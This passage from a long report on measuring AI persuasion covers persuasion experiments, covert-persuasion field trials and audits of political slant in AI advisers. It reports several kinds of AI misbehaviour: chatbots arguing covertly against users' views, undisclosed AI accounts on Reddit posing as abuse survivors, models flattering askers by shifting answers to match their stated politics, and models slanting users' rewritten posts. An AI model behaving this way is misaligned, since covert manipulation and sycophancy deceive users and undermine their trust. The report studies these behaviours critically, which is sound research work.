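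To see why, suppose the AIs' influence has vanished after a month, and any two of the three ratings would have a correlation of 0.8 without that influence. People who gave a higher second rating than their first one predicted will still tend to give a higher third rating, because each rating is an imperfect measure of the same underlying view. The slope of the third rating on the second, controlling for the first, is 0.8 / 1.8 ≈ 0.44. Multiplying it by the immediate gap gives an indirect effect of 2.9 × 0.44 ≈ 1.3 points, even though the two groups no longer differ.

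### AI against expert human persuaders

The longest follow-up comes from the British experiments that compared AI with human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) published them in June as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* and added the follow-up in a later version. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants did not know whether they were typing to a human or a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

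In three of the experiments, the persuaders tried to change views on British policies. The team worked hard to find good human opponents and offered most of them large incentives. The best performers in several groups could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Influence in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
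| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research on issues they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, see which of their past conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their influence rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. But the AI only matched the coached debaters when it was limited to human message length and typing speed (a difference of 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

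These results are strong evidence that AI is better than skilled strangers at persuading people by text. They are weaker evidence about human persuasion in general, because the canvassers' experience came from talking with people and none of the persuaders knew their audience. The software also prevented humans from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, which probably slowed them down.

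#### Donations to Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI about a neutral topic. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve.

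Compared with the neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Claude led by 14.7 pence because the share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average. People may be more willing to donate from a bonus they have just received than from their own savings, so the amounts would not necessarily be the same in ordinary fundraising.

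#### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the team invited everyone back. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the same issues again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Those who had taken part in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the first. The results for the people who returned were:

| | Immediate influence | Influence at follow-up | Retention |
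|---|---|---|---|
| AI, policy views | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders, policy views | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the new donations. Claude's lead over the canvassers was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, which rules out a lead close to the original 14.7.

The AI's influence on policy views was still detectable, and its lead over the human persuaders was 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). If we divide the intervals at follow-up by the immediate influences, retention could be anywhere from 3% to 26% for the AI and from −15% to 26% for humans. These ranges overlap too much to show that views last longer when an AI has changed them. Hackenburg and colleagues claim only that the AI kept at least as large a share of its influence as the humans did.

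The published sample sizes imply that at least 30% of the original participants in the policy experiments did not return. Return rates were similar for people who had talked with AI and with humans, and AI remained more persuasive than humans under bounds that allowed for uneven dropout. But the remaining 1.9-point shift comes from a comparison with the control group, and a small difference in return rates could erase it. If 70% of the AI group and 67% of the control group had returned, and ratings had a standard deviation of 25, simple Lee bounds could lower the estimate by more than 2 points. The team preregistered the main experiments but not the follow-up.

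Even so, influence probably fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If political influence kept shrinking to 40% of its size every month, as the one-month result in the *Science* experiments might suggest, only 1% would remain after five months and about 0.01% after ten. The estimate of 14% and the lower end of its interval are both far above that. This evidence is indirect because it combines experiments with different models and issues.

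### What a fading influence means

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that demand effects or careless answers can't easily explain an influence that lasts for months. This is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained, since few people would still be trying to please researchers over a conversation they had ten months earlier. The argument doesn't show what happened to the other 11 points. Some people may have changed their minds and then changed back, while others may have reported a higher number at the time without changing their minds.

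A shift can also affect a decision before it fades. Participants' donations to Save the Children stayed with the charity, although the conversations had no detectable effect on what they gave months later. Similarly, a voter who moves towards a candidate the day before an election and moves back a week later has still cast the vote. For decisions like these, the influence on the day matters most, and it may be much closer to 12.9 points than to 1.9.

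A lasting shift also doesn't show that the adviser deserved to influence the person. People may remember a sound argument for years, or a false claim that nobody corrected. In the British experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. If people can't recognize false claims during the conversation, they may have little reason to discard them later. A shift that fades is equally ambiguous, because people may have heard a good counterargument or forgotten good evidence.

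Retention after one conversation can also understate the influence of an adviser that people use regularly. Suppose each monthly conversation adds 10 points in the same direction, and 40% of the total influence survives until the next one. The influence just after each conversation then approaches

10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points

and never falls much below 6.7 in between. This is probably too high, because an adviser that repeats its arguments is unlikely to add the full 10 points every time, and people may hear opposing arguments between conversations. Researchers have begun to collect the data needed to check, for example in *Talk2AI* (2026), where people discussed one topic with an AI over four weeks.

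## Measuring influence in everyday use

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. In everyday use, people decide for themselves whether to ask an AI adviser about a topic such as nuclear power, how to phrase the question and when to stop. They may only want to know whether their electricity bill will go up.

Measurements from paid ten-minute conversations could overestimate or underestimate everyday influence. Most people may never raise the subject with an AI adviser. Those who do may be undecided and easier to persuade than the average study participant, or they may get the one fact they wanted and leave before hearing any argument.

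### Access and use

Researchers can randomly decide who gets an adviser, but not who will talk to it about nuclear power. The comparison they can randomize gives the effect of access, averaged over everyone who received the adviser, including people who never mentioned the subject. If access matters only through those conversations, then

access effect = share who discuss the subject × average influence on them

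If the adviser shifts views by 10 points among the 5% of people who discuss nuclear power with it, the access effect is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect.

Comparing the 5% who discussed the subject directly with everyone else would bring back self-selection. It is safer to divide the access effect by the share who discussed the subject, which gives 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. If some of the control group discuss it with another AI, researchers subtract their share first, so with 5% in the access group and 2% in the control group, they would divide by 0.03. The result is the complier average causal effect, the average influence on people who discuss the subject only because they have access.

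This method assumes that the adviser has no effect on people who never discuss nuclear power with it. That could be wrong if, for instance, they chat with it instead of reading a newspaper that covers energy policy. Dividing by 0.05 also magnifies the standard error, from 0.3 points for the access effect to 6 points for the effect on users.

A paid experiment measures a third number, the average influence if everybody had the conversation. Suppose that average is 10 points. If the 5% who would ask on their own would move by 16 points, the access effect is 0.8 points. If they would move by only 4, it is 0.2. The paid experiment would give about 10 in both cases, because these people make up so little of its sample.

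### Receiving and accepting a message

The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that a voter has to receive a message before she can accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues applied this idea to chatbots in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) and measured the two steps separately.

Survey experiments tested the accept step. In one, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The conversation raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher a month later. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case had about the same effect.

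For the receive step, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot. One offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two statements to the chatbot. If the 5-point effect held for those 73, the average shift among everyone who saw the advertisement would be 0.009 × 5 ≈ 0.04 points. Even this may be too high because, judging by the transcripts, paid survey participants seemed to engage more with the chatbot than people who came through Meta.

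Campaigns have had similar response rates. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political says the firm sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per 100 texts. The share of voters who replied could be higher if some received several texts.

Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. This comparison depends heavily on how much they discount the video's effect. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's survey effect would survive in the real world, and used the lowest answer, 1%, rather than the median, 14%. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. With the median answer, a video would move its viewers by 0.7 points instead of 0.05, and its cost would fall to about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot's.

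Better models help mainly with the accept step. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a later study with 19,145 participants, found that newer models outperformed campaign advertisements. But even a more persuasive chatbot needs people's attention, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, sees getting it as a major obstacle, as Tappin does.

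The company behind a popular AI adviser already has people's attention, at least for some subjects. According to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the question is asked. Such a company could try to influence users by changing how the adviser answers political questions, without needing to buy advertisements.

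### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues covertly

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports a preregistered field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions for eight weeks. One group used a custom-built chatbot that, without telling them, argued against each person's earlier view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used the unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

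The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, those shifts would be about 0.9 and 9 points. When the policy question had only two possible answers, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

The open conversation had an effect close to those in paid survey experiments, so the covert chatbot's small effect can't be explained by unusually stubborn participants or a policy on which nobody changes their mind. The large gap must come from differences between the two kinds of persuasion. Everyone in the third group was assigned a conversation about the policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade, and its purpose was plain, which could have produced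 a larger demand effect.

What the 0.034 implies about the chatbot's persuasiveness depends on how many people discussed the policy with it:

| Share who discussed the policy | Implied influence on them, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.34 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.07 |

If the policy came up 10% of the time, covert persuasion would rarely be possible, but when it was, it would work about as well as the open conversation. At 50%, the chatbot would have many opportunities to persuade people but would usually fail. The first case is more worrying because the same chatbot could have much more influence in a month when many people are discussing the policy.

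A design like this also allows a more direct check. If the two chatbots behave identically until someone mentions the policy, the covert instructions can't affect who raises it. Researchers can therefore compare the people who raised it across the two groups, without dividing by anything.

The estimate of 0.034 is also uncertain. If the groups were equal in size and first and second ratings had a correlation of 0.8, its standard error would be about 0.026, and the 95% interval would run from roughly −0.02 to 0.09. That interval would include zero influence and an influence more than twice the estimate, but nothing near 0.36.

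Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. This seems right for covert persuasion that happens only when the user raises the subject. But the experiment tested one economic policy, and people may ask about candidates more often in the week before an election. A chatbot could also bring up the policy without being asked, at a greater risk of discovery.

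The comparison between the first two groups also leaves out any influence that the covert and unmodified chatbots had in common.

A week before the experiment appeared, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in studies have not carried over to the real world. The experiment supports this view better than the lack of visible cases does, because a half-point shift in public opinion would not show up in an ordinary poll of 1,000 people, which has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

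### What eight weeks could miss

#### Slow accumulation

Chen and colleagues expected chatbots to become more persuasive as users came to trust them. Eight weeks is only a partial test, because some people will use the same adviser for years. If every eight weeks added 0.034 standard deviations and none of it faded, the total would be 0.22 after a year and 1.1 after five years. If only 40% remained after each month, as in the one-month follow-up to the *Science* experiments, about 16% would remain after eight weeks, and the total would level off at 0.034 / (1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.04. The long-run influence could therefore be very large or very small, depending almost entirely on how much of each shift lasts.

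#### Views that people have not formed yet

The covert chatbot argued against views that participants already held. People may be easier to influence on a question they have never considered, such as how to regulate a new technology, because they have no position to defend and have heard few of the arguments.

An experiment by the AI company Anthropic offers some indirect evidence. According to a Russian-language news report, Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, 50 professional analysts used the company's Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme run by a fictional farming cooperative. They made four choices about method, each between two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the AI would favour, and the AI had instructions to argue well without distorting the data.

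The analysts chose the AI's option 86% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if its preference had no effect. Those who already had a preference abandoned it in 60% of cases when the AI favoured the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. The AI had far more influence here than the covert chatbot did. But the analysts were required to make these choices and to work with the AI, and the researchers had strengthened its preferences. Choosing a statistical method is also very different from choosing a political side.

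#### A small push in one direction

The eight-week experiment pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. If both groups were the same size and moved equally, average opinion would not change. An adviser that pushed everyone in the same direction would shift the average. In an electorate of 10 million, a shift of 1 percentage point is a net change of 100,000 people, enough to decide a close referendum.

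### Looking for a common drift

If a million people each take advice from a different friend, and each friend moves one person's view by 10 points, up or down at random, the shifts largely cancel out. The average view typically moves by about 10 / √1,000,000 = 0.01 points. A single adviser that moves everyone up by half a point has fifty times that effect on the average. Researchers therefore have to look for a consistent direction in the average shift across many users.

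An AI can push users in the same direction even when they ask it different questions. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) randomly assigned some of about 4,000 Americans to talk with an AI about inflation for up to five minutes. People mostly asked about their own household budgets, and the AI generally recommended cutting back. The advice changed how their expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending. The advice may have been good for each household, but if millions of households followed it at once, businesses would sell less.

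The cleanest way to detect a drift in political views is to randomly assign people to one of two AI advisers, let them use it as they like for several months, and then compare the two groups' average answers to a broad set of questions. This detects only differences between the advisers' effects. Measuring the full effect of either one would require a comparison group that gets no AI advice, which is increasingly hard to find.

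Researchers can run a cheaper but weaker test when a company replaces its model. Suppose the replacement happens in March. Between February and June, average support for nuclear power rises from 50 to 52 among the company's users and from 54 to 55 among a rival's users. The estimated effect of the new model is 2 − 1 = 1 point. This assumes that support in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if they differ in age or politics.

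Averages across all users can also hide shifts that differ from user to user. CITP Blog reports preliminary results from 160 American ChatGPT users, who asked the same election questions in their own accounts with the memory feature on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned 0.10 standard deviations further towards the user's own party. This result doesn't show whether anyone's views changed. If such answers did shift users' views, researchers could detect it by scoring each change in view as towards or away from the user's own side.

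#### The sample size

Small drifts need very large studies. For an 80% chance of detecting an influence of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level,

people per group = 2 × 7.85 × (1 − ρ²) / d²

where ρ is the retest correlation, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², the values for the significance level and the chance of detection. At ρ = 0.8:

| Influence in standard deviations | People per group |
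|---|---|
| 0.36 | 44 |
| 0.10 | 565 |
| 0.03 | 6,280 |

Detecting an influence of 0.03 without using first ratings would take about 17,400 people per group. With first ratings, a team has to start with about 9,000 per group if 30% of participants drop out.

Searching for drift on many questions requires even more people. With 100 questions and no real drift, about five would look significant by chance. Dividing the 5% threshold by 100 prevents most of these false alarms but raises the required sample from 6,280 to about 14,900 people per group.

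A larger sample doesn't protect against uneven dropout, either, which could easily create or conceal an influence this small.

### Consent and privacy

Large AI companies have enough users for such studies, and outside researchers can sometimes reach people on public forums. Either group could experiment on people who don't know they are taking part.

Researchers at the University of Zurich did this between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) report in *How Far Did They Go?* that 34 undisclosed AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments. To tailor some of the arguments, language models inferred users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. In 43% of the 1,532 comments later released, the AI claimed an identity or personal experience of its own.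 Some accounts posed as trauma counsellors or abuse survivors.

Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part in the experiment. The researchers told its moderators only in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users in late April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the draft paper was withdrawn from public view.

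The team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cites experts' warnings that malicious actors could use generative AI to manipulate public opinion. That risk is a good reason to study covert persuasion, but it does little to justify practising it on people who had no chance to refuse.

The experiment was also a limited guide to everyday influence. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which users award to arguments that change or seriously challenge their view. That is about 8 per 100 comments, but some of those users might have changed their minds anyway after reading other replies. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have also asked for counterarguments, unlike most users of an AI adviser.

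Researchers can get consent without revealing exactly what they are testing. They can tell people that a chatbot may try to influence their opinions on some subjects, let them leave at any time, and explain everything at the end. But people who know that researchers may read their conversations could avoid politics, which would make the measured access effect too small.

Reading the conversations also raises a privacy problem, because they may include details about health, money or other people who never agreed to take part. Software on each participant's device can protect privacy better by checking whether a conversation mentioned nuclear power and sending the researchers only a yes or no. But the software will make mistakes, which matter when few people discuss the subject. Suppose 5% of participants discuss it, and the software catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of everyone else. It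 would report a share of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.4%. Dividing an access effect of 0.5 points by that share gives an influence of 7.8 points on those who discussed it, when the true figure is 10.

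## Auditing what the adviser says and leaves out

An output audit is a systematic check of an adviser's recorded answers for framing, emphasis and omission. A small team can collect thousands of answers in a day, while detecting an influence of 0.03 standard deviations on people's views takes thousands of participants. An audit can show which way an adviser leans, on which topics and since which update, but not whether anyone's views moved. Researchers can use the results to decide where to look for a drift in users' views.

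### The steps of an audit

An auditor samples questions people really ask, collects several answers to each, and codes each answer by its content. The auditor then checks that coders agree and compares the results across topics and model versions.

Many early audits gave models multiple-choice political questionnaires, which few users do. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) is instead built from 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. About 32,100 of the English ones concerned political matters, and the team drew 212 issues from these, such as AI regulation. Annotators then turned the messages that asked for help with writing into 3,916 templates by replacing the subject with a blank and keeping everything else, even the spelling mistakes. Combining every template with every issue, in neutral, positive and negative wordings, gives 212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576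 prompts.

Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the team collected five answers per prompt. Five answers to one prompt tell an auditor less than single answers to five prompts, because they tend to resemble each other:

effective number of answers = total answers / (1 + (answers per prompt − 1) × correlation)

If an audit collects five answers for each of 1,000 templates, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.6, the 5,000 answers provide as much information as about 1,470 independent ones (5,000 / 3.4). Adding templates therefore usually helps more than collecting more answers to each prompt.

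Two members of the team coded 500 answers on a scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate code for refusals, and disagreed on 14. That is 97.2% agreement, but a high percentage can be misleading when one code is rare. Suppose two coders each flag 5% of answers as misleading and agree on 92% of all answers. They would agree on 90.5% by flagging at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

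kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is only 0.015 / 0.095 ≈ 0.16 for the two coders who flag rare cases. It is about 0.97 for the 500 coded answers, if both coders used each code as often as it appears in the final labels.

A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, coded the remaining answers. It sometimes confused "only" with "mostly", but almost never coded a favourable text as unfavourable.

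The team tested eight models in November 2024, so the results describe systems that few people still use. When the prompt took no side, GPT-4o-mini had a majority stance on 180 of the 212 issues. The stance was neutral on 69 and consistently favourable or unfavourable on the other 111. Hardly anyone wants a neutral text on some of those 111 issues, such as domestic violence. But the model also wrote favourably about gender-inclusive language, which divides Americans. On all but three of the 20 issues for which the team had voter data, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The voters were volunteers on a political website, so they may not represent either party well.

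Running the same prompts on every new version would also help with the test described earlier, in which researchers compare users' views before and after a company replaces its model. If an audit shows that the new model writes more favourably about nuclear power, researchers can predict the direction of any shift in users' views before they measure it.

### What to record

An auditor who saves only the final answers will often be unable to explain a lean. A useful log contains:

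| Record | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | Later answers depend on earlier messages |
| The exact model version and date | Companies change models without changing the product's name |
| Hidden instructions | A single sentence in them can change the lean |
| Sources retrieved, with their text | The slant may come from the search results, and web pages change |
| The order of the points | Some readers stop after the first paragraph |
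| Language, account settings and memory | The same question can get different answers |

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) shows why hidden instructions belong in the log. The social network X has a button that asks its AI model, Grok, to explain a post. The team rebuilt this feature from X's published instructions and ran it five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Each run gave three claims of context, 1,170 in all. The share of claims that supported the post's position was 35% for pro-choice posts and more than half for pro-life posts. After adjusting for repeated measurements, the difference was 24 percentage points (interval 9 to 38).

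The team then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Without the guideline for Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, the difference was no longer significant. The team could not have found this cause from the claims alone, and most companies make such causes harder to find. Tsirtsis and colleagues also think it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act requires developers to test for such leanings or disclose them.

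### Framing, emphasis and omission

An answer can be slanted in several ways, and a single rating of "bias" mixes them together. Framing is the choice of description, for instance whether reactors are "clean" or "risky". Emphasis is how much space each side gets and which side comes first. Omission is what the answer leaves out, which an auditor can measure only against a list of points agreed in advance. Simple measures of the three are:

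framing score = (favourable − unfavourable descriptions) / all descriptions

emphasis score = (words for − words against) / (words for + words against)

coverage gap = share of listed points for that appear − share of listed points against that appear

Suppose a list contains ten considerations for new nuclear plants and ten against. An adviser's answer mentions seven of those in favour and four of those against, so the coverage gap is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. It spends 180 words on the case for and 120 on the case against, so its emphasis score is (180 − 120) / 300 = 0.2. It uses three favourable descriptions, three unfavourable ones and two neutral ones, so its framing score is zero. Average position is a separate measure of order. If all seven points in favour come first, their average position is 4, and that of the points against is 9.5.

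Total coverage also matters, because an answer with one point on each side has a gap of zero but leaves out 18 of the 20 considerations. The answer in the example covers 11 of the 20, or 55%.

One answer is poor evidence of a lean. If an adviser picked 11 of the 20 points at random, about 37% of its answers would have a gap of at least 0.3 in either direction. The gap would have a standard deviation of about 0.23 across answers, so the average over 50 independent answers would have a standard error of about 0.03. An average gap of 0.3 would then be clear evidence of a lean.

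#### Who draws up the list

The people who write the list can create or hide a gap. Suppose the seven points the adviser mentioned in favour include low carbon emissions, cleaner air, slower warming and help in meeting climate targets. A critic of nuclear power might reasonably merge these four into one. The list then has seven points in favour, the answer covers four of them, and the gap falls from 0.30 to 4/7 − 4/10 = 0.17, although the answer hasn't changed.

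Listing ten points on each side is also a choice, and it implies that the two cases are about equally rich. That is fair for some questions but absurd for others, such as whether vaccines cause autism. An answer to that question should not score well for giving both sides the same number of arguments.

Auditors can have supporters and opponents each list the strongest arguments for their own side, let each group challenge the other's list, and ask a third group to decide which arguments to merge. The list should be final before anyone sees the adviser's answers. Auditors can then repeat the calculation with each side's preferred list. If the gap has the same direction with both lists, the choice of list probably didn't cause it.

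### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias. One of these, "asymmetric coverage", combines what an answer emphasizes with what it omits. The others are dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, and refusing to answer without good reason.

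The company's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than its earlier ones. They stayed close to neutral on mild questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones, most of all on charged liberal questions. The test left out answers that use web search, so it misses any slant from the choice of sources.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. To interpret that figure, an auditor would need to know what share of responses are political. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones, compared with 1% if one in 100 were.

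Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposite sides, such as a case for the Democrats' healthcare policy and a case for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on this measure of even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The small differences at the top mean little. The test conditions also differed, since some models ran with their usual hidden instructions and others, including GPT-5 and Gemini, ran without any. Anthropic notes that such instructions can appreciably change the result.

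Even-handedness in this sense means fairness between users, not balance within an answer. An adviser that writes an excellent one-sided essay for everyone who asks would score well, but each user would read only one side. The test separately checks whether answers acknowledge opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Low figures are partly appropriate, since many prompts asked for a persuasive text, but a 95% score for even-handedness doesn't mean that users usually see both sides.

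Both companies chose the questions, wrote the standard and used their own models to grade. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so an outside auditor could check its work by rerunning the test with different topics or a different grader.

### Readers as judges of slant

Another approach is to ask ordinary people whether a model's answers seem slanted. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans, who compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, users perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Giving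 the models a short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans.

When members of both parties see the same lean, partisan suspicion probably doesn't explain it. But readers judge framing and emphasis better than omission, because someone who has never heard of an argument won't notice that it's missing. Seeing two answers side by side helps only if one includes the argument. Readers also judge slant against what they consider normal, so a model could seem neutral by repeating assumptions that most Americans share.

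### AI graders that share the lean

Human coders can't read a million answers, so most large audits use a language model as the grader. If the grader leans the same way as the adviser, it may rate slanted text as neutral. For example, if an adviser's answers lean by 0.3 on some scale and the grader treats a lean of 0.2 as neutral, the grader will report a lean of 0.1.

Using a second model as a check helps less than it seems to. In a comparison of individual pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This shows that the models are consistent with each other, but two graders with the same lean would also agree. A shared lean is plausible because Röttger and colleagues found similarity among models from different developers. The clearest exceptions were on questions about Chinese politics, where Qwen,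 a Chinese model, was more favourable to China than the other models were.

Graders can also interpret the same instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that its two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one merely said that the issue was complex, while Claude marked such pairs down. A grader may also favour text simply because a machine wrote it. *AI–AI bias* found that language models consistently preferred items described by other language models to items described by humans. This preference could distort an audit that compares an adviser's answers with a human-written encyclopedia.

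Auditors can test a grader with mirrored texts. They write one answer with seven points for nuclear power and four against, and another with the numbers reversed. A sound grader should score them +0.3 and −0.3. If it gives +0.1 and −0.5, both scores are 0.2 too low, and the auditors can correct for that or choose another grader. They can also give the grader a narrower task. Checking whether an answer mentions the cost of storing waste leaves less room for political judgement than deciding whether the answer is fair.

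### Answers that depend on who is asking

An adviser may have no single political lean to measure, because its answers can depend on who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models three sets of political questions and changed only what the asker said about themselves. When the asker said nothing about themselves, the models' answers to 500 strongly partisan survey questions were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

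Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models treated the unidentified asker as a researcher who expected left-leaning answers. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. This is suggestive, but a model's account of its reasons may not match what produced its answer. The wording "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could also be read as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. A weaker version, in which the asker claimed to work for a conservative or a progressive think tank, produced a smaller effect in the same direction, so role-play probably isn't the whole explanation.

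The language of a question also affects the answer. Fortune (2026) reports an audit in which researchers asked models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 84% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Auditors who test only in English would learn little about what Chinese-speaking users read.

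#### Whole conversations

People also reveal their views gradually, so an audit of first answers can miss most of the adviser's adjustment to them. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 people each considered one of 50 controversial topics. Some debated it with a standard chatbot, some with a chatbot that had personal information about them, and some only read a statement. The participants' opinions barely changed, but the chatbots' positions moved substantially towards theirs. Both sides moved more when the chatbot had personal information, and shifts were most likely after a participant told a personal story.

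The finding about the chatbots is better supported than the one about the people. With about 89 participants per group and a retest correlation of 0.8, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

An average can hide this kind of accommodation. Suppose an adviser starts every conversation about nuclear power with a coverage gap of 0.1. By the fifth turn, the gap is 0.5 with supporters and −0.3 with opponents. If the groups are the same size, the average is still 0.1, but each user hears mostly their own side. Auditors therefore need to calculate the gap at each turn, separately for users with different views. The IssueBench and Anthropic tests examine only one answer to one prompt.

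Auditors can compare model versions over several turns by replaying the same user messages to each version. The later messages may stop making sense once the answers differ, so a second language model often has to play the user, and auditors then need to check its behaviour against real conversations.

### When the adviser rewrites a person's own words

People also ask AI systems to improve their writing, and an auditor can compare the result with the original text. Tsirtsis and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute, asked nine models to improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Software scored the stance of each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using human-labelled examples. The researchers measured bias as the rewritten post's score minus the original's.

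Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable on every topic in the main test except atheism, and models from other developers behaved similarly. The opinions the models gave when asked directly correlated only moderately with these changes (0.41). On atheism, they gave favourable opinions but made posts less favourable, so an audit that only asked for their opinions would have got the direction of the change wrong.

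Some of the measured bias may come from tone. AI-written text tends to be upbeat, which could make it resemble a favourable post on any subject. The test topics included Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and a model that favours both may be producing upbeat text more than expressing an ideology. Tone can't explain all of the bias, because the models also pushed posts against the death penalty, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation*.

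To estimate what small edits could do across a social network, the team used a model in which people combine their original opinion with the opinions they see. Let λ be the weight that people give to their original opinion, and m the share of a writer's opinion that survives the rewriting. If everyone has the same λ, every post passes through the AI, and influence is evenly spread across the network, then

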